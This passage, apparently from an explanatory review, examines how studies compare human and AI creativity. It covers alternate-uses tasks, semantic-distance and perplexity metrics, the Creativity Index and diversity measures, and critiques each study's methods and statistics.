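
A person's idea count reflects memory, effort and typing speed within a time limit, while a chatbot's mostly reflects its default settings and what the researcher asked for. When Koivisto and Grassini tried out their task without setting a number of ideas, ChatGPT-3.5 always gave ten and ChatGPT-4 gave seven or eight. A researcher can get more by repeatedly asking "What else?" The much longer lists ChatGPT-4o produced in Domanti and colleagues' experiment are therefore weak evidence of its creativity.

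Running the same model many times also makes it harder to judge how certain the results are. Koivisto and Grassini ran each of three chatbots 11 times and analysed the 33 sessions as if they were 33 people. They stopped at 11 because the chatbots had begun to repeat answers across sessions.

If the question is how ChatGPT-4 performs on this task, more runs give a more precise answer. If the question is how AI performs, the runs are not independent. Statisticians use a standard formula to estimate how many independent observations a group of similar ones is worth:

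effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between models, which is the intraclass correlation applied to models instead of stories. If ρ is 0.5, 11 runs of one model count as 11 / 6, or about 1.8, independent observations, and 81 runs count as about 2.0. No number of runs would count as more than 2. To learn more about AI in general, researchers have to test more models, preferably from different companies. Koivisto and Grassini's three chatbots were Copy.ai, which ran on GPT-3 technology, and two versions of ChatGPT, so all 33 sessions relied on OpenAI's models.

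### Average and best in the 2023 comparisons

Two early studies show how much these choices affect the results. *Artificial muses* (Haase and Hanel, 2023) compared 100 working adults in the United States with five chatbots, including the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The people had three minutes per object to list uses for pants, a ball, a tyre, a fork and a toothbrush. For each object, the chatbots answered the question "What can you do with…?" and then up to three requests for more ideas. Six raters scored the originality of the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. Haase and Hanel then averaged the ratings of each participant's answers for each object.

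| Object | People | Chatbots | People who beat the best chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pants | 2.43 | 2.03 | 42 |
| Ball | 2.22 | 2.08 | 26 |
| Tyre | 2.36 | 2.62 | 7 |
| Fork | 2.37 | 1.78 | 43 |
| Toothbrush | 2.14 | 1.96 | 39 |

Haase and Hanel found no statistically significant difference overall and concluded that the chatbots were as original as people. That conclusion is too strong. The people had the higher average for four of the five objects, and with only five chatbots, even a fairly large gap, like the one for pants, may not reach significance.

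The chatbots also gave two to three times as many ideas. Haase and Hanel call this figure "not very meaningful", because they had decided more or less arbitrarily how often to ask for more. The extra ideas did not give the chatbots an advantage in originality, since Haase and Hanel averaged the ratings.

Haase and Hanel also tested GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023. They expected the raters to guess that its answers came from an AI, so they scored the answers only with a model trained on past human ratings. They report that, averaged over the five objects, 9.4% of people were more creative than GPT-4. The share ranged from 29% for the ball to none for the tyre.

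Koivisto and Grassini's study from the same spring included 256 people and 33 chatbot sessions. The objects were a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Six raters scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers analysed both the average and the best score for each object. The next table shows the scores averaged over the four objects.

| | Chatbot sessions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer: mean score | 2.91 | 2.47 |
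| Average answer: lowest and highest score | 2.21 to 3.69 | 1.00 to 3.56 |
| Best answer: mean score | 3.61 | 3.18 |
| Best answer: lowest and highest score | 2.71 to 4.63 | 1.00 to 4.25 |

The chatbots scored higher than people on both summaries. Of the individual chatbots, only ChatGPT-4 got significantly higher scores from the raters than people did. For the box, it suggested a "cat amusement park", which the raters preferred to the "cat playhouse" that a person and ChatGPT-3.5 had both suggested.

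The paper's title, *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence*, is based on the highest score for each object. A person had the top-rated answer for the rope, the pencil and the candle. For the box, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 both reached 4.83, against 4.67 for the best person. This is weak evidence that the most creative people are better than AI, because there were almost eight times as many people as chatbot sessions. If both groups' scores came from the same bell curve, the highest of 256 would typically be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 33 only about 2.1. When the scores are averaged over all four objects, as in the table, a chatbot session has the highest score on the raters' scale.

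The difference is clearer among the lowest scores. In 7% of cases, even a person's best answer for an object was rated below 2, which never happened with a chatbot. Koivisto and Grassini suggest that some people lost track of the goal, could not get past the obvious uses or were not motivated. Weak human answers do not explain the whole gap, because the chatbots stayed ahead when the researchers left out the lowest-scoring people.

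Two groups can also have the same average but very different extremes. Suppose people and a model both average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for people and 0.3 for the model. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the people would score above 3.5, compared with about 0.04% of the model's runs. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) describes a recent study by Dawei Wang of HKU Business School and colleagues, in which people and AI models had nearly identical averages but greater human diversity gave people an advantage.

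### The replication with more time

Carolus and colleagues collected their replication data in January 2024. Fifty people did the original 30-second version, and 50 did the version with two minutes and new instructions. The chatbots' lead on best answers disappeared in the longer version because people's best answers improved, while the chatbots' did not change significantly.

More time also allows more ideas, and more ideas raise the best score. Carolus and colleagues adjusted for the number of answers, so the longer lists should not account for all of the improvement. The set of chatbots also differed between the two versions. Google's Bard gave no usable output in the original version, so it appears only in the longer one, alongside ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Copy.ai.

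The ratings did not confirm that the best people beat AI, because the top rating was 5 out of 5 for both groups. This tie does not show whether their best ideas were equally good, since 5 is the highest mark on the scale and only two raters marked each answer.

### Pairs of people and pairs with AI

The same problems arise when people work with AI. Roger Beaty, Clin Lai and two colleagues compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of a person and GPT-4o, assigning people at random to a human or AI partner (McAuliffe 2026, *Q&A*, for Penn State). The partners took turns listing unusual uses for objects and writing short stories.

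The pairs with AI gave about 12 uses per object and the human pairs about 10. GPT-4o's ideas were also longer, at roughly 13 words against 3. The pairs with AI seemed more original, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, the study's preprint, calls the advantage "illusory". The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another, and this gap widened as they worked. People's own answers were also less creative when their partner was GPT-4o. Lai suggests that they may have been less engaged.

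The claim that the human pairs were more creative is therefore based mainly on the variety of their ideas and on what people contributed themselves. The press article reports only that the AI advantage in originality disappeared, not that humans had one.

The adjustment for length is also open to dispute. Some of the extra words were probably padding, but others may have improved the ideas, and creativity tests traditionally reward elaboration. With typical answers of 3 and 13 words, there may be few human and AI ideas of similar length to compare. Koivisto and Grassini's word limit avoided this problem, but their study therefore did not test how the chatbots respond without a limit.

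## Computed originality: semantic distance, predictability and overlap with existing text

A rarity score depends on who else takes the test. Computed metrics instead compare each answer with a large body of existing text, such as billions of words from the web, so the score stays the same whoever else takes part. For short answers, researchers mostly calculate how far the answer is in meaning from the object in the question. For stories and other longer texts, they calculate how predictable the wording is, or how much of it already appears online.

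### Word vectors and semantic distance

A word vector is a list of numbers that works like a word's coordinates on a map. Word vectors work because words with related meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. For example, a researcher might count how often each of three words appears near "wood" and near "hand".

| Word | Near "wood" | Near "hand" |
|---|---|---|
| hammer | 4 | 3 |
| nail | 3 | 4 |
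| tissue | 0 | 5 |

Each row is an arrow on a flat map, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows shows how nearly they point the same way. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the lengths of both arrows, which are all 5 here:

hammer and nail: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

hammer and tissue: (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.60

Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine, so "hammer" is 0.04 from "nail" and 0.40 from "tissue". Real vectors have several hundred numbers instead of two. Some methods build them from counts like these, and others get them by training a small neural network to guess a word from its neighbours.

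Researchers score an alternate use by measuring the semantic distance between the object and the answer. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, give the example of a shovel used to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle between the vectors for the object and the answer is 68 degrees, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of that angle (0.37), or 0.63. For single words, the distance is 0.46 between "coffee" and "drink", and 0.93 between "coffee" and "write". The method fits an old theory in psychology that creative people connect ideas that lie far apart in memory.

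To score an answer of several words, researchers have to combine its word vectors into one, and their choice of method can reverse the results. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, compared two methods on uses for a box and a rope suggested by 171 people. When they added the vectors, longer answers got lower semantic distances, although human raters had given longer answers higher marks, and the scores correlated negatively with the human ratings (r = −0.37). When they multiplied the vectors element by element, longer answers got higher distances and the correlation became strongly positive.

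Beaty and Johnson therefore built their free scoring website, SemDis, mainly around multiplication. Many researchers have used it since, including Koivisto and Grassini, who chose multiplication to compare people and chatbots. Multiplying pushes nearly all scores towards the top. In Beaty and Johnson's first study, the average distances ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the object and the set of vectors. This helps explain why the scores of Koivisto and Grassini's chatbots and people differed by only 0.04. Multiplying also raises the scores of longer answers, which favours a model that writes at length, as GPT-4o did in the experiment with pairs.

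SemDis also works only in English and ignores word order, so "a cat on a box" and "a box on a cat" get the same score. *CAP* describes a 2025 successor platform that replaces the older vectors with a more recent version.

### How closely distance follows human ratings

Beaty and Johnson compared people's semantic distance scores with human ratings of the same people's answers in three datasets and found correlations of 0.91, 0.75 and 0.45. The 0.45 correlation came from a test with only one object, a brick, which gave less information about each person.

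These figures are high partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They used a statistical model to estimate what several raters' scores have in common and what the scores from five sets of word vectors have in common, then correlated the two estimates. This removes variation specific to one rater or one set of vectors. Without this step, agreement between individual raters and individual sets of vectors on uses for a box ranged from 0.21 to 0.48.

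The match is weaker still for single answers. Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.20 with human ratings, which means the two share only 4% of their variation. Scoring models trained on human ratings have reached correlations of about 0.8. The results for people look better because errors on single answers partly cancel out when each person's scores are averaged. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using automated scores to assess individuals.

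Averaging cannot remove an error that shifts all of an author's scores in the same direction. If a chatbot usually writes in a way that raises semantic distance, its average score will be too high however many answers the researcher collects.

Beaty and Johnson also looked at which kind of human judgment semantic distance most resembles. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people read a noun and named a verb that could go with it. Raters scored the verbs for novelty, creativity and appropriateness, meaning how well they made sense with the noun.

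| Rating by people | Correlation with distance, 62 participants | Correlation with distance, 56 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Creativity | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Appropriateness | −0.81 | −0.93 |

Distance was therefore an excellent stand-in for novelty in the second group, but verbs further from their nouns tended to make less sense with them. The formula measures only originality, one half of the standard definition of creativity, and its scores tend to be higher when the other half, effectiveness, is lower. Beaty and Johnson call distance "a novelty metric". They warn that anyone could cheat the test by typing random words, and advise researchers to screen answers before scoring them.

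Human ratings also correlate more strongly than semantic distance with measures from outside the test. In the first dataset, people's creative hobbies and achievements correlated at 0.43 with the ratings of their answers and at 0.21 with semantic distance. Openness to experience correlated at 0.30 with the ratings and at 0.03 with distance. In the other two datasets, openness did correlate with distance, but at most half as strongly as with the ratings.

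### The Divergent Association Task

The Divergent Association Task asks people to name ten very different words. It does not use an object, which removes the problem of combining words into phrases. The words must be single English nouns, excluding names and technical terms. The score is the average distance between the words, multiplied by 100. Usually only the first seven valid words count, which form 21 pairs, so a few spelling mistakes do not invalidate a list. In the miniature map above, "hammer", "nail" and "tissue" form three pairs with distances of 0.04, 0.40 and 0.20, which average 0.21, for a score of 21. With real word vectors, most people score between 50 and 100.

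In the largest comparison on this task, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that the better half of the people had a higher average score than every model. A model can still beat most people without reaching that average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the better half lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, which is higher than about 79% of people. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often, it averaged 85.6. That was higher than 72% of the human scores but still below the average of the better half.

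Scores on the test are hard to compare across studies. The same 85.6 would rank higher in Hubert and colleagues' 2024 study, where people averaged 76.95 with a standard deviation of 6.13. If their scores followed a bell curve, 85.6 would beat about 92% of them. The two groups of people may have differed, since Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' participants came to the test's own website, often after reading about it in the news. The scoring also differed, because Hubert and colleagues counted every suitable word instead of the first seven. Some researchers also use different word vectors. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* (2026) uses a set called Word2vec, while Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used one called GloVe.

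The models also repeat words across lists, which the score for a single list cannot show. At its default setting, GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. GPT-4-turbo, a later version that scored lower, used "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word in human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. If the same good list were submitted ten times, the tenth would score as high as the first, though few people would call it creative.

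Small changes to the prompt also changed the models' scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher when asked to choose words with varied etymologies than when given the standard instructions. Every model scored lower when asked only for a list of ten words than it did on the real task, so the models were at least responding to the instruction to make the words different.

### From word lists to stories

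The same research group scored stories and poems by divergent semantic integration, which is the average distance between the vectors for the words in a passage. Each vector takes the surrounding sentence into account. They also used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression that counts how many distinct chunks a text contains for its length, so repetitive text scores low.

For film synopses, the two measures ranked people and AI in opposite orders. The human synopses scored higher than the models' on the distance between words but lower on complexity.

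People's haiku scored higher on both measures, possibly because they followed the form less closely. Haiku traditionally centre on nature, and the words in the human poems were further in meaning from "nature" than those in most of the models' poems. A poem that departs from the theme can draw on a wider range of words and so score higher, even if a judge would consider it a weaker haiku.

### Perplexity

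Perplexity is a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns each word a probability, given the words before it, and the formula combines the probabilities:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Here N is the number of words, p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ is the probability of the second, and so on. A perplexity of 4 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among four equally likely words.

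If a model gives the first three words of "the dog chased cats" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the perplexity of the whole phrase depends on the probability it gives "cats".

| Phrase | Probability of last word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| the dog chased cats | 1/2 | 2.4 |
| the dog chased clouds | 1/16 | 4 |
| the dog chased of | 1/4,096 | 16 |

The second phrase is a little more imaginative than the first. The third is ungrammatical and has by far the highest perplexity. A high perplexity score alone therefore cannot distinguish a fresh image from a mistake.

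Perplexity also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, because a phrase that is common in one model's training text may be rare in another's.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (*AI as Humanity's Salieri*, 2024) tried to calculate originality by checking how much of a text someone could assemble from pieces already on the web. They call the result the Creativity Index.

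The calculation starts with a minimum length, L. The program finds every run of at least L consecutive words that also appears somewhere in a large collection of web pages. The L-uniqueness of the text is the share of its words that fall outside all these runs:

L-uniqueness = words outside every matching run of L or more words / all words

The Creativity Index adds up the L-uniqueness for every L from 5 to 12, because nearly all word sequences shorter than 5 words have appeared before and almost none longer than 12 have.

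Take a passage of 20 words in which one run of eight words and another of five, with no overlap, already appear online.

| Minimum length L | Words inside a match | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 8 | 12/20 = 0.60 each |
| 9, 10, 11 and 12 | 0 | 1.00 each |

The total is 0.35 + 3 × 0.60 + 4 × 1.00 = 6.15, out of a possible 8. The long match lowers the total more than the short one because it counts at four values of L instead of one.

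Lu, Sclar and colleagues compared passages by professional novelists, poets and speakers with text from five models of the time, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Each model continued from an opening sentence or line written by a person. The human texts scored 52% higher for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, with an average of 66%. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference to its score.

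A second version of the measure also counted close paraphrases as matches. With this version, the human lead for novels grew from 52% to 103%, which suggests that the models' passages were less original than their exact wording made them look.

A famous text would normally score zero because the web contains many copies of it. Lu, Sclar and colleagues therefore removed any page that copied, quoted or cited a human text before they scored that text. This is reasonable, but the removed pages may also have contained other phrases that would have counted as matches, and the researchers compared the models' texts with the full collection.

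The collection had to be older than the novels, so that it contained no copies of them, and similar to the text the models had trained on. But GPT-4 had learned from newer and private text, so many phrases that it reproduced would have looked original. The researchers therefore built a substitute collection from text written by three other AI models, and the human novelists scored 30% higher than GPT-4 against it. That result is much weaker evidence of human originality, because a collection of AI text will contain more of another AI's phrases than a novelist's, even if the novelist's prose is ordinary.

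Some comparisons between human authors fit common opinion. Classic literature scored about 14% higher than books published in 2023, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*. Lu, Sclar and colleagues suggest that the classics scored higher because they have richer language and more complex themes. A simpler possible explanation is that they contain old-fashioned phrases that few people now write online.

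### Professional writers test unusual wording

Experienced readers can judge whether rare word sequences are creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to do so. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from *The New Yorker* and 50 by two versions of OLMo, a model whose developers have published its training text. The researchers cut the passages into short expressions, and three writers judged whether each selected expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. Together with a small follow-up on newer models, the study produced 8,618 annotations.

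Saakyan and colleagues then calculated how unusual each expression's wording was, using a version of perplexity based on counts in OLMo's training text. For each word, a program finds the longest run of words immediately before it that also occurs in that text, and checks how often that word comes next. If "the bottom of the" occurred 1,000 times and "heart" followed it five times, "heart" would get a probability of 0.005.

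An increase of one standard deviation in perplexity, a measure of how unusual the wording is, roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. But writers judged expressions in the most unusual quarter creative only about 9% of the time. This is partly because they rarely gave the label at all, finding only 7% of the selected expressions novel. The more serious problem for the metric is that about 25% of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity.

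One example is "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." Each part is a common sequence of words, but the writer who marked it praised it for joining the body to the act of writing and foreshadowing emotion. By contrast, GPT-5 had a character say a blessing in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is very unusual wording but didn't fit the passage.

The study also found that unusual expressions fitted their context as well as ordinary ones did in the human passages, but in the OLMo passages, the more unusual an expression was, the less likely it was to fit. For the larger model, one standard deviation more perplexity cut the odds of fitting by almost 40%. A high perplexity score was therefore more likely to indicate a misfit in AI text, and comparing the two groups on perplexity alone would have given the models credit for some of their errors.

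GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 did not clearly show the same pattern, but each wrote only five passages. The odds that writers would call an expression creative were about half as high for these two models as for humans.

Saakyan and colleagues also compared the Creativity Index with GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, as a judge of novelty. They used a separate collection of paired imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by AI, from which three expert writers had chosen the one they preferred. GPT-5 identified the novel expressions in each text, and the researchers counted them per word. Both measures predicted the experts' preferences. An increase of one standard deviation raised a text's odds of being preferred by a factor of 1.88 for GPT-5's count and 1.66 for the Creativity Index.

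The AI judge did slightly better, but the uncertainty around the two figures is much larger than the gap between them. In an analysis that included both measures, the Creativity Index added nothing useful to GPT-5's count, and there was only weak evidence that the count added anything to the Creativity Index.

### Four measures in three fields

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether any automatic measure works across different kinds of creative work. The study tested the Creativity Index, perplexity, an AI judge and a measure of repeated sentence patterns. The last of these finds common sequences of parts of speech, such as article, noun, verb, article, noun, on the assumption that more original writing repeats fewer of them.

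They assembled three collections, each with a creative and an uncreative half. The first contained 150 story plots by people, which they labelled creative, and 150 by AI. The second contained practical problems with unconventional and conventional solutions. The third contained research papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected, matched for the quality of their methods and presentation. The table shows average scores. Higher scores should mean more creative work in every column except the one for sentence patterns.

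| Work | Label | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common sentence pattern | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story plots | Creative (human) | 0.72 | 7.03 | 77% | 2.69 |
| Story plots | Uncreative (AI) | 0.53 | 7.36 | 97% | 2.02 |
| Problem-solving | Unconventional | 0.76 | 13.98 | 39% | 3.02 |
| Problem-solving | Conventional | 0.75 | 14.11 | 32% | 2.60 |
| Research papers | Accepted | 0.71 | 8.62 | 55% | 2.84 |
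| Research papers | Rejected | 0.71 | 8.50 | 63% | 2.85 |

The Creativity Index clearly separated creative from uncreative story plots, but not solutions or papers. Perplexity was slightly higher for the uncreative half in the first two collections, and the scores of the two halves overlapped heavily in all three. Unconventional solutions used common sentence patterns more often than conventional ones did, the opposite of what a measure of creativity should show. The AI judge did better than the formulas on problem-solving but had its own problems, which a later section covers.

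The labels are open to challenge. For the plots, "creative" meant "written by a person", so a measure could pass the test by recognising the style of AI writing. Graduate students who compared pairs of examples without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 73% of the time. Conference acceptance is also a rough guide to a paper's originality. Still, a measure that captures new ideas should give accepted and rejected papers somewhat different scores, even if the labels are imperfect, and the Creativity Index gave both groups the same average.

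The choice of settings also made a large difference. Lu, Liu and colleagues calculated the Creativity Index for the plots with different ranges of L and two text collections. They report it as an average between 0 and 1 instead of a sum.

| Text collection | Range of L | Human plots | AI plots | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 5 only | 0.48 | 0.26 | 85% |
| Dolma sample | 5 to 7 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 36% |
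| Dolma sample | 5 to 11 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Pile sample | 5 only | 0.65 | 0.47 | 38% |
| Pile sample | 5 to 11 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 6% |

People scored higher than AI every time, by 6% to 85%. The 66% that Lu, Sclar and colleagues report therefore depends on their settings and is not a general measure of the gap between human and AI creativity.

### Unusual wording and new ideas

Most of these failures occur because the formulas work on words, and the same idea can be expressed in different words. "Use a brick to hold a door open" is one of the most common answers in the Alternate Uses Task. "Arrest the portal's swing with an oblong of fired clay" is the same idea, but it would probably score higher on both perplexity and the Creativity Index. Conversely, a researcher may describe a discovery in the field's standard phrases so that other researchers can understand it. That could explain why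 the accepted papers looked no more original than the rejected ones.

The formulas also don't measure whether a text makes sense. Random words are far apart in meaning, are hard to predict and rarely match anything online, so semantic distance, perplexity and the Creativity Index would all give them high scores. This is a small problem in ordinary psychology experiments, because people who try to be creative rarely answer with nonsense. It is a bigger risk with a model run at a high temperature or trained to raise one of these scores.

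Measuring meaning instead of wording does not necessarily help. Lu, Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the five main concepts in a text, then calculated the average distance between them. In a test with 30 creative and 30 uncreative examples from each collection, the average distance was 0.402 for both unconventional and conventional solutions, and slightly higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones. Two concepts can be far apart even if thousands of people have already combined them. To find out whether an idea is new, someone would have to search for earlier versions of it, however they were worded.

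This is also one reason computed scores can differ from readers' judgments of the same work, as they did in a comparison of 200 stories described in a later section.

### The case for formulas

A computed metric always gives the same text the same score if the program and settings stay the same, whereas human raters get tired and disagree. Scoring thousands of answers by hand also takes a lot of paid work, which Beaty and Johnson point out excludes teachers and researchers who have no assistants. In one of their word-association studies, two of the three human raters agreed with each other at 0.61, while one of those two agreed with a set of word vectors at 0.80. They argue that ratings by the students who usually score creativity tests are an imperfect measure too.

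An error in a formula is also easier to find and correct, as Koivisto and Grassini did with "DIY". Lu, Liu and colleagues could recalculate the Creativity Index with new settings, whereas a human panel would have had to read the 300 plots again, and its members might have changed their minds.

Computed scores are repeatable only if the researcher publishes the settings and the text collection. Much of the work is also still manual, because someone has to correct the spelling and remove nonsense before running the program. When companies keep their training data secret, researchers using the Creativity Index have difficulty telling whether a model wrote a phrase or copied it.

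A formula that receives only the text also cannot mark a poem down because someone said that an AI wrote it, whereas human raters may. Its scores can still favor one kind of author, since AI and people write differently. Lu, Sclar and colleagues used the Creativity Index to detect AI writing by treating low scores as a sign that a machine had produced the text. This worked well on stories, and also on news articles and mathematical proofs, where it beat a leading detector. Because the index can separate AI-written proofs from human ones, it probably measures habits of phrasing as well as creativity.

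Comparing people and AI with a computed measure requires evidence that the measure tracks human judgment within each group's work. Most of this evidence comes from human writing alone. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues acknowledge that studies have linked their measure for stories to readers' ratings of texts by people, but that the link still needs testing on texts by language models.

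## Diversity: scoring a set of answers instead of single ones

Suppose a thousand people each ask the same chatbot for an unusual use for a brick, and most of them get a planter for herbs. Raters who each see only one of these answers may all give it 4 out of 5, so the chatbot earns a high average for what is nearly a single idea. Computed originality scores don't detect the repetition either, because they are calculated for one text at a time.

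Raters rarely see enough answers to notice repetition. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 351 people rate about 2,600 metaphors, and each person saw 24 of them. A rater who did spot a repeat could at most mark down the copy they saw second, so the scores would depend on the order in which the two appeared. Rarity scoring compares answers with one another, but it still scores each answer separately, while diversity is a property of the whole set.

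### Two sets of five ideas

In an invented example, five people each bring one use for a brick, and a panel rates the ideas from 1 to 5.

| Person | Set A | Rating | Set B | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planter for herbs | 4 | Grind it up for paint | 5 |
| 2 | Planter for a cactus | 4 | Heat it as a foot warmer | 4 |
| 3 | Planter for moss | 3 | Drum | 3 |
| 4 | Planter for flowers | 3 | Phone stand | 2 |
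| 5 | Phone stand | 2 | Doorstop | 2 |

Both sets average 3.2. To compare their diversity, researchers use an embedding model, a program that turns a whole sentence into one vector. They take the cosine for every pair of ideas and average the results. Five ideas make ten pairs. Say that two planters have a similarity of 0.9 and any other pair 0.2. Set A has six pairs of planters and four other pairs:

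average pairwise similarity, set A = (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.62

For set B it is 0.20. Some researchers report diversity as 1 minus this figure, which gives 0.38 and 0.80.

The other common measure is the number of distinct ideas, which is two for set A and five for set B. Because a plain count treats an idea that came up once like one that came up a thousand times, some researchers use an effective number, which weights each idea by its share p of the answers:

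effective number = 1 / (p₁^p₁ × p₂^p₂ × …)

With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, set A has an effective number of 1.65. Set B, with five equal shares, has exactly 5.

Counting distinct ideas requires someone to decide whether a herb planter and a cactus planter are the same idea. Pairwise similarity avoids that decision, but its scores depend on the embedding model, so a 0.4 in one study may not be comparable to a 0.4 in another.

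### People who work with AI

The best-known early result comes from Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's 2024 experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Some of the 293 writers could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative and better written than those of people who wrote alone, but the stories also resembled one another more. Doshi and Hauser measured the similarity by comparing each story with the average vector of all the others.

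*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is a meta-analysis that takes a weighted average of results from 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total. It reports Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

| Question | Studies | Comparisons | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI more creative than people? | 21 | 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
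| Are people more creative with AI's help? | 12 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| Are their ideas more diverse with AI's help? | 4 | 6 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

The first result is not significant, but this does not show that people and AI are equally creative. The near-zero average combines large results in opposite directions. AI did better on the Alternate Uses Task (g = 0.86) and people did better at creative writing (g = −0.72), so the average depends on how many comparisons of each kind researchers happened to run. A single study, by Luning Sun and colleagues, supplied 52 of the 100 comparisons. Holzner and colleagues checked that no one comparison drives the result by dropping comparisons one at a time, which does not test that study's influence. When they adjusted for results that seemed to be missing from the literature, the average changed to 0.36 in AI's favour.

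The average also combines results from different kinds of scorers. According to the list of included studies, experts scored 17 of the 100 comparisons, other human raters 72, formulas 6 and an AI model 5. Experts mostly judged creative writing, while the formulas and the AI model scored short tests such as naming unrelated words. A gap between two groups of studies could therefore come from the task or the scorer, and averaging hides both differences.

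The loss of diversity is the largest of the three effects but has the least data behind it, four studies with 1,017 participants. Those studies measured the diversity of ideas from people who had AI's help, not the diversity of AI's own ideas.

### Product ideas from students and GPT-4

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) tested AI's own ideas in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 50 students in a business school course thought up physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had the March 2023 version of GPT-4 write 200 more, half of them after seeing six successful student ideas. About 20 college-age Americans then said how likely they were to buy each product, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100%.

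| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Likelihood of buying | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Novelty, as rated by a separate panel | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Judged one at a time, GPT-4's ideas were clearly better than the students' and only slightly less novel. As a set, however, they were about twice as similar to one another as the students' ideas were, clustering around a narrow range of products for students, such as water bottles, study aids and dorm organisers.

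Terwiesch and colleagues then calculated the same measure for data from three earlier studies. Léonard Boussioux and colleagues had collected business ideas for reusing and recycling materials, in two rounds (problems, then solutions), and compared people's ideas with ideas from GPT-4 guided by humans. Hubert and colleagues had also asked their participants and GPT-4 to imagine the consequences of unlikely events. Claire Stevenson and colleagues had given 42 Dutch students and GPT-3 the Alternate Uses Task.

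| Data | Similarity, people | Similarity, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boussioux and colleagues, problems | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Boussioux and colleagues, solutions | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Hubert and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Stevenson and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The AI ideas were more alike every time, with effect sizes from d = 0.38 for Stevenson's data to d = 5.54 for one of Boussioux's conditions. The 5.54 is so large partly because each idea is scored by its average similarity to all the others in its pool, and these averages vary little. The raw difference is easier to interpret. Across all the data, including the product ideas, similarity was 0.09 higher among AI ideas than among human ideas (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14).

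These comparisons set a crowd of people against one model, which favors the people. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) avoided this by comparing 102 people with seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. On the Alternate Uses Task, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but the average distance between two models' lists was 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's lists (d = 2.2). The gap was also large on two word-association tests (d = 2.0 and 1.4). People who use different chatbots may therefore still get similar answers.

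### Shared phrasing and the missing baseline

Two answers can get a high similarity score because they contain the same idea or because they sound alike. AI models tend to write in a uniform style, while the students in the product study used rhetorical questions and personal anecdotes. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas in the same neutral product-catalogue voice. Between 80% and 90% of the similarity gap between the AI and student ideas remained, so most of it came from the ideas rather than the style.

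Wenger and Kenett's check is less reassuring than they suggest. When they kept only one-word answers, such as "doorstop", the distance between models rose to 0.71 and the distance between people to 0.85. The gap was still significant, but it had halved from 0.28 to 0.14, so some of the original gap may have come from the phrasing of longer answers.

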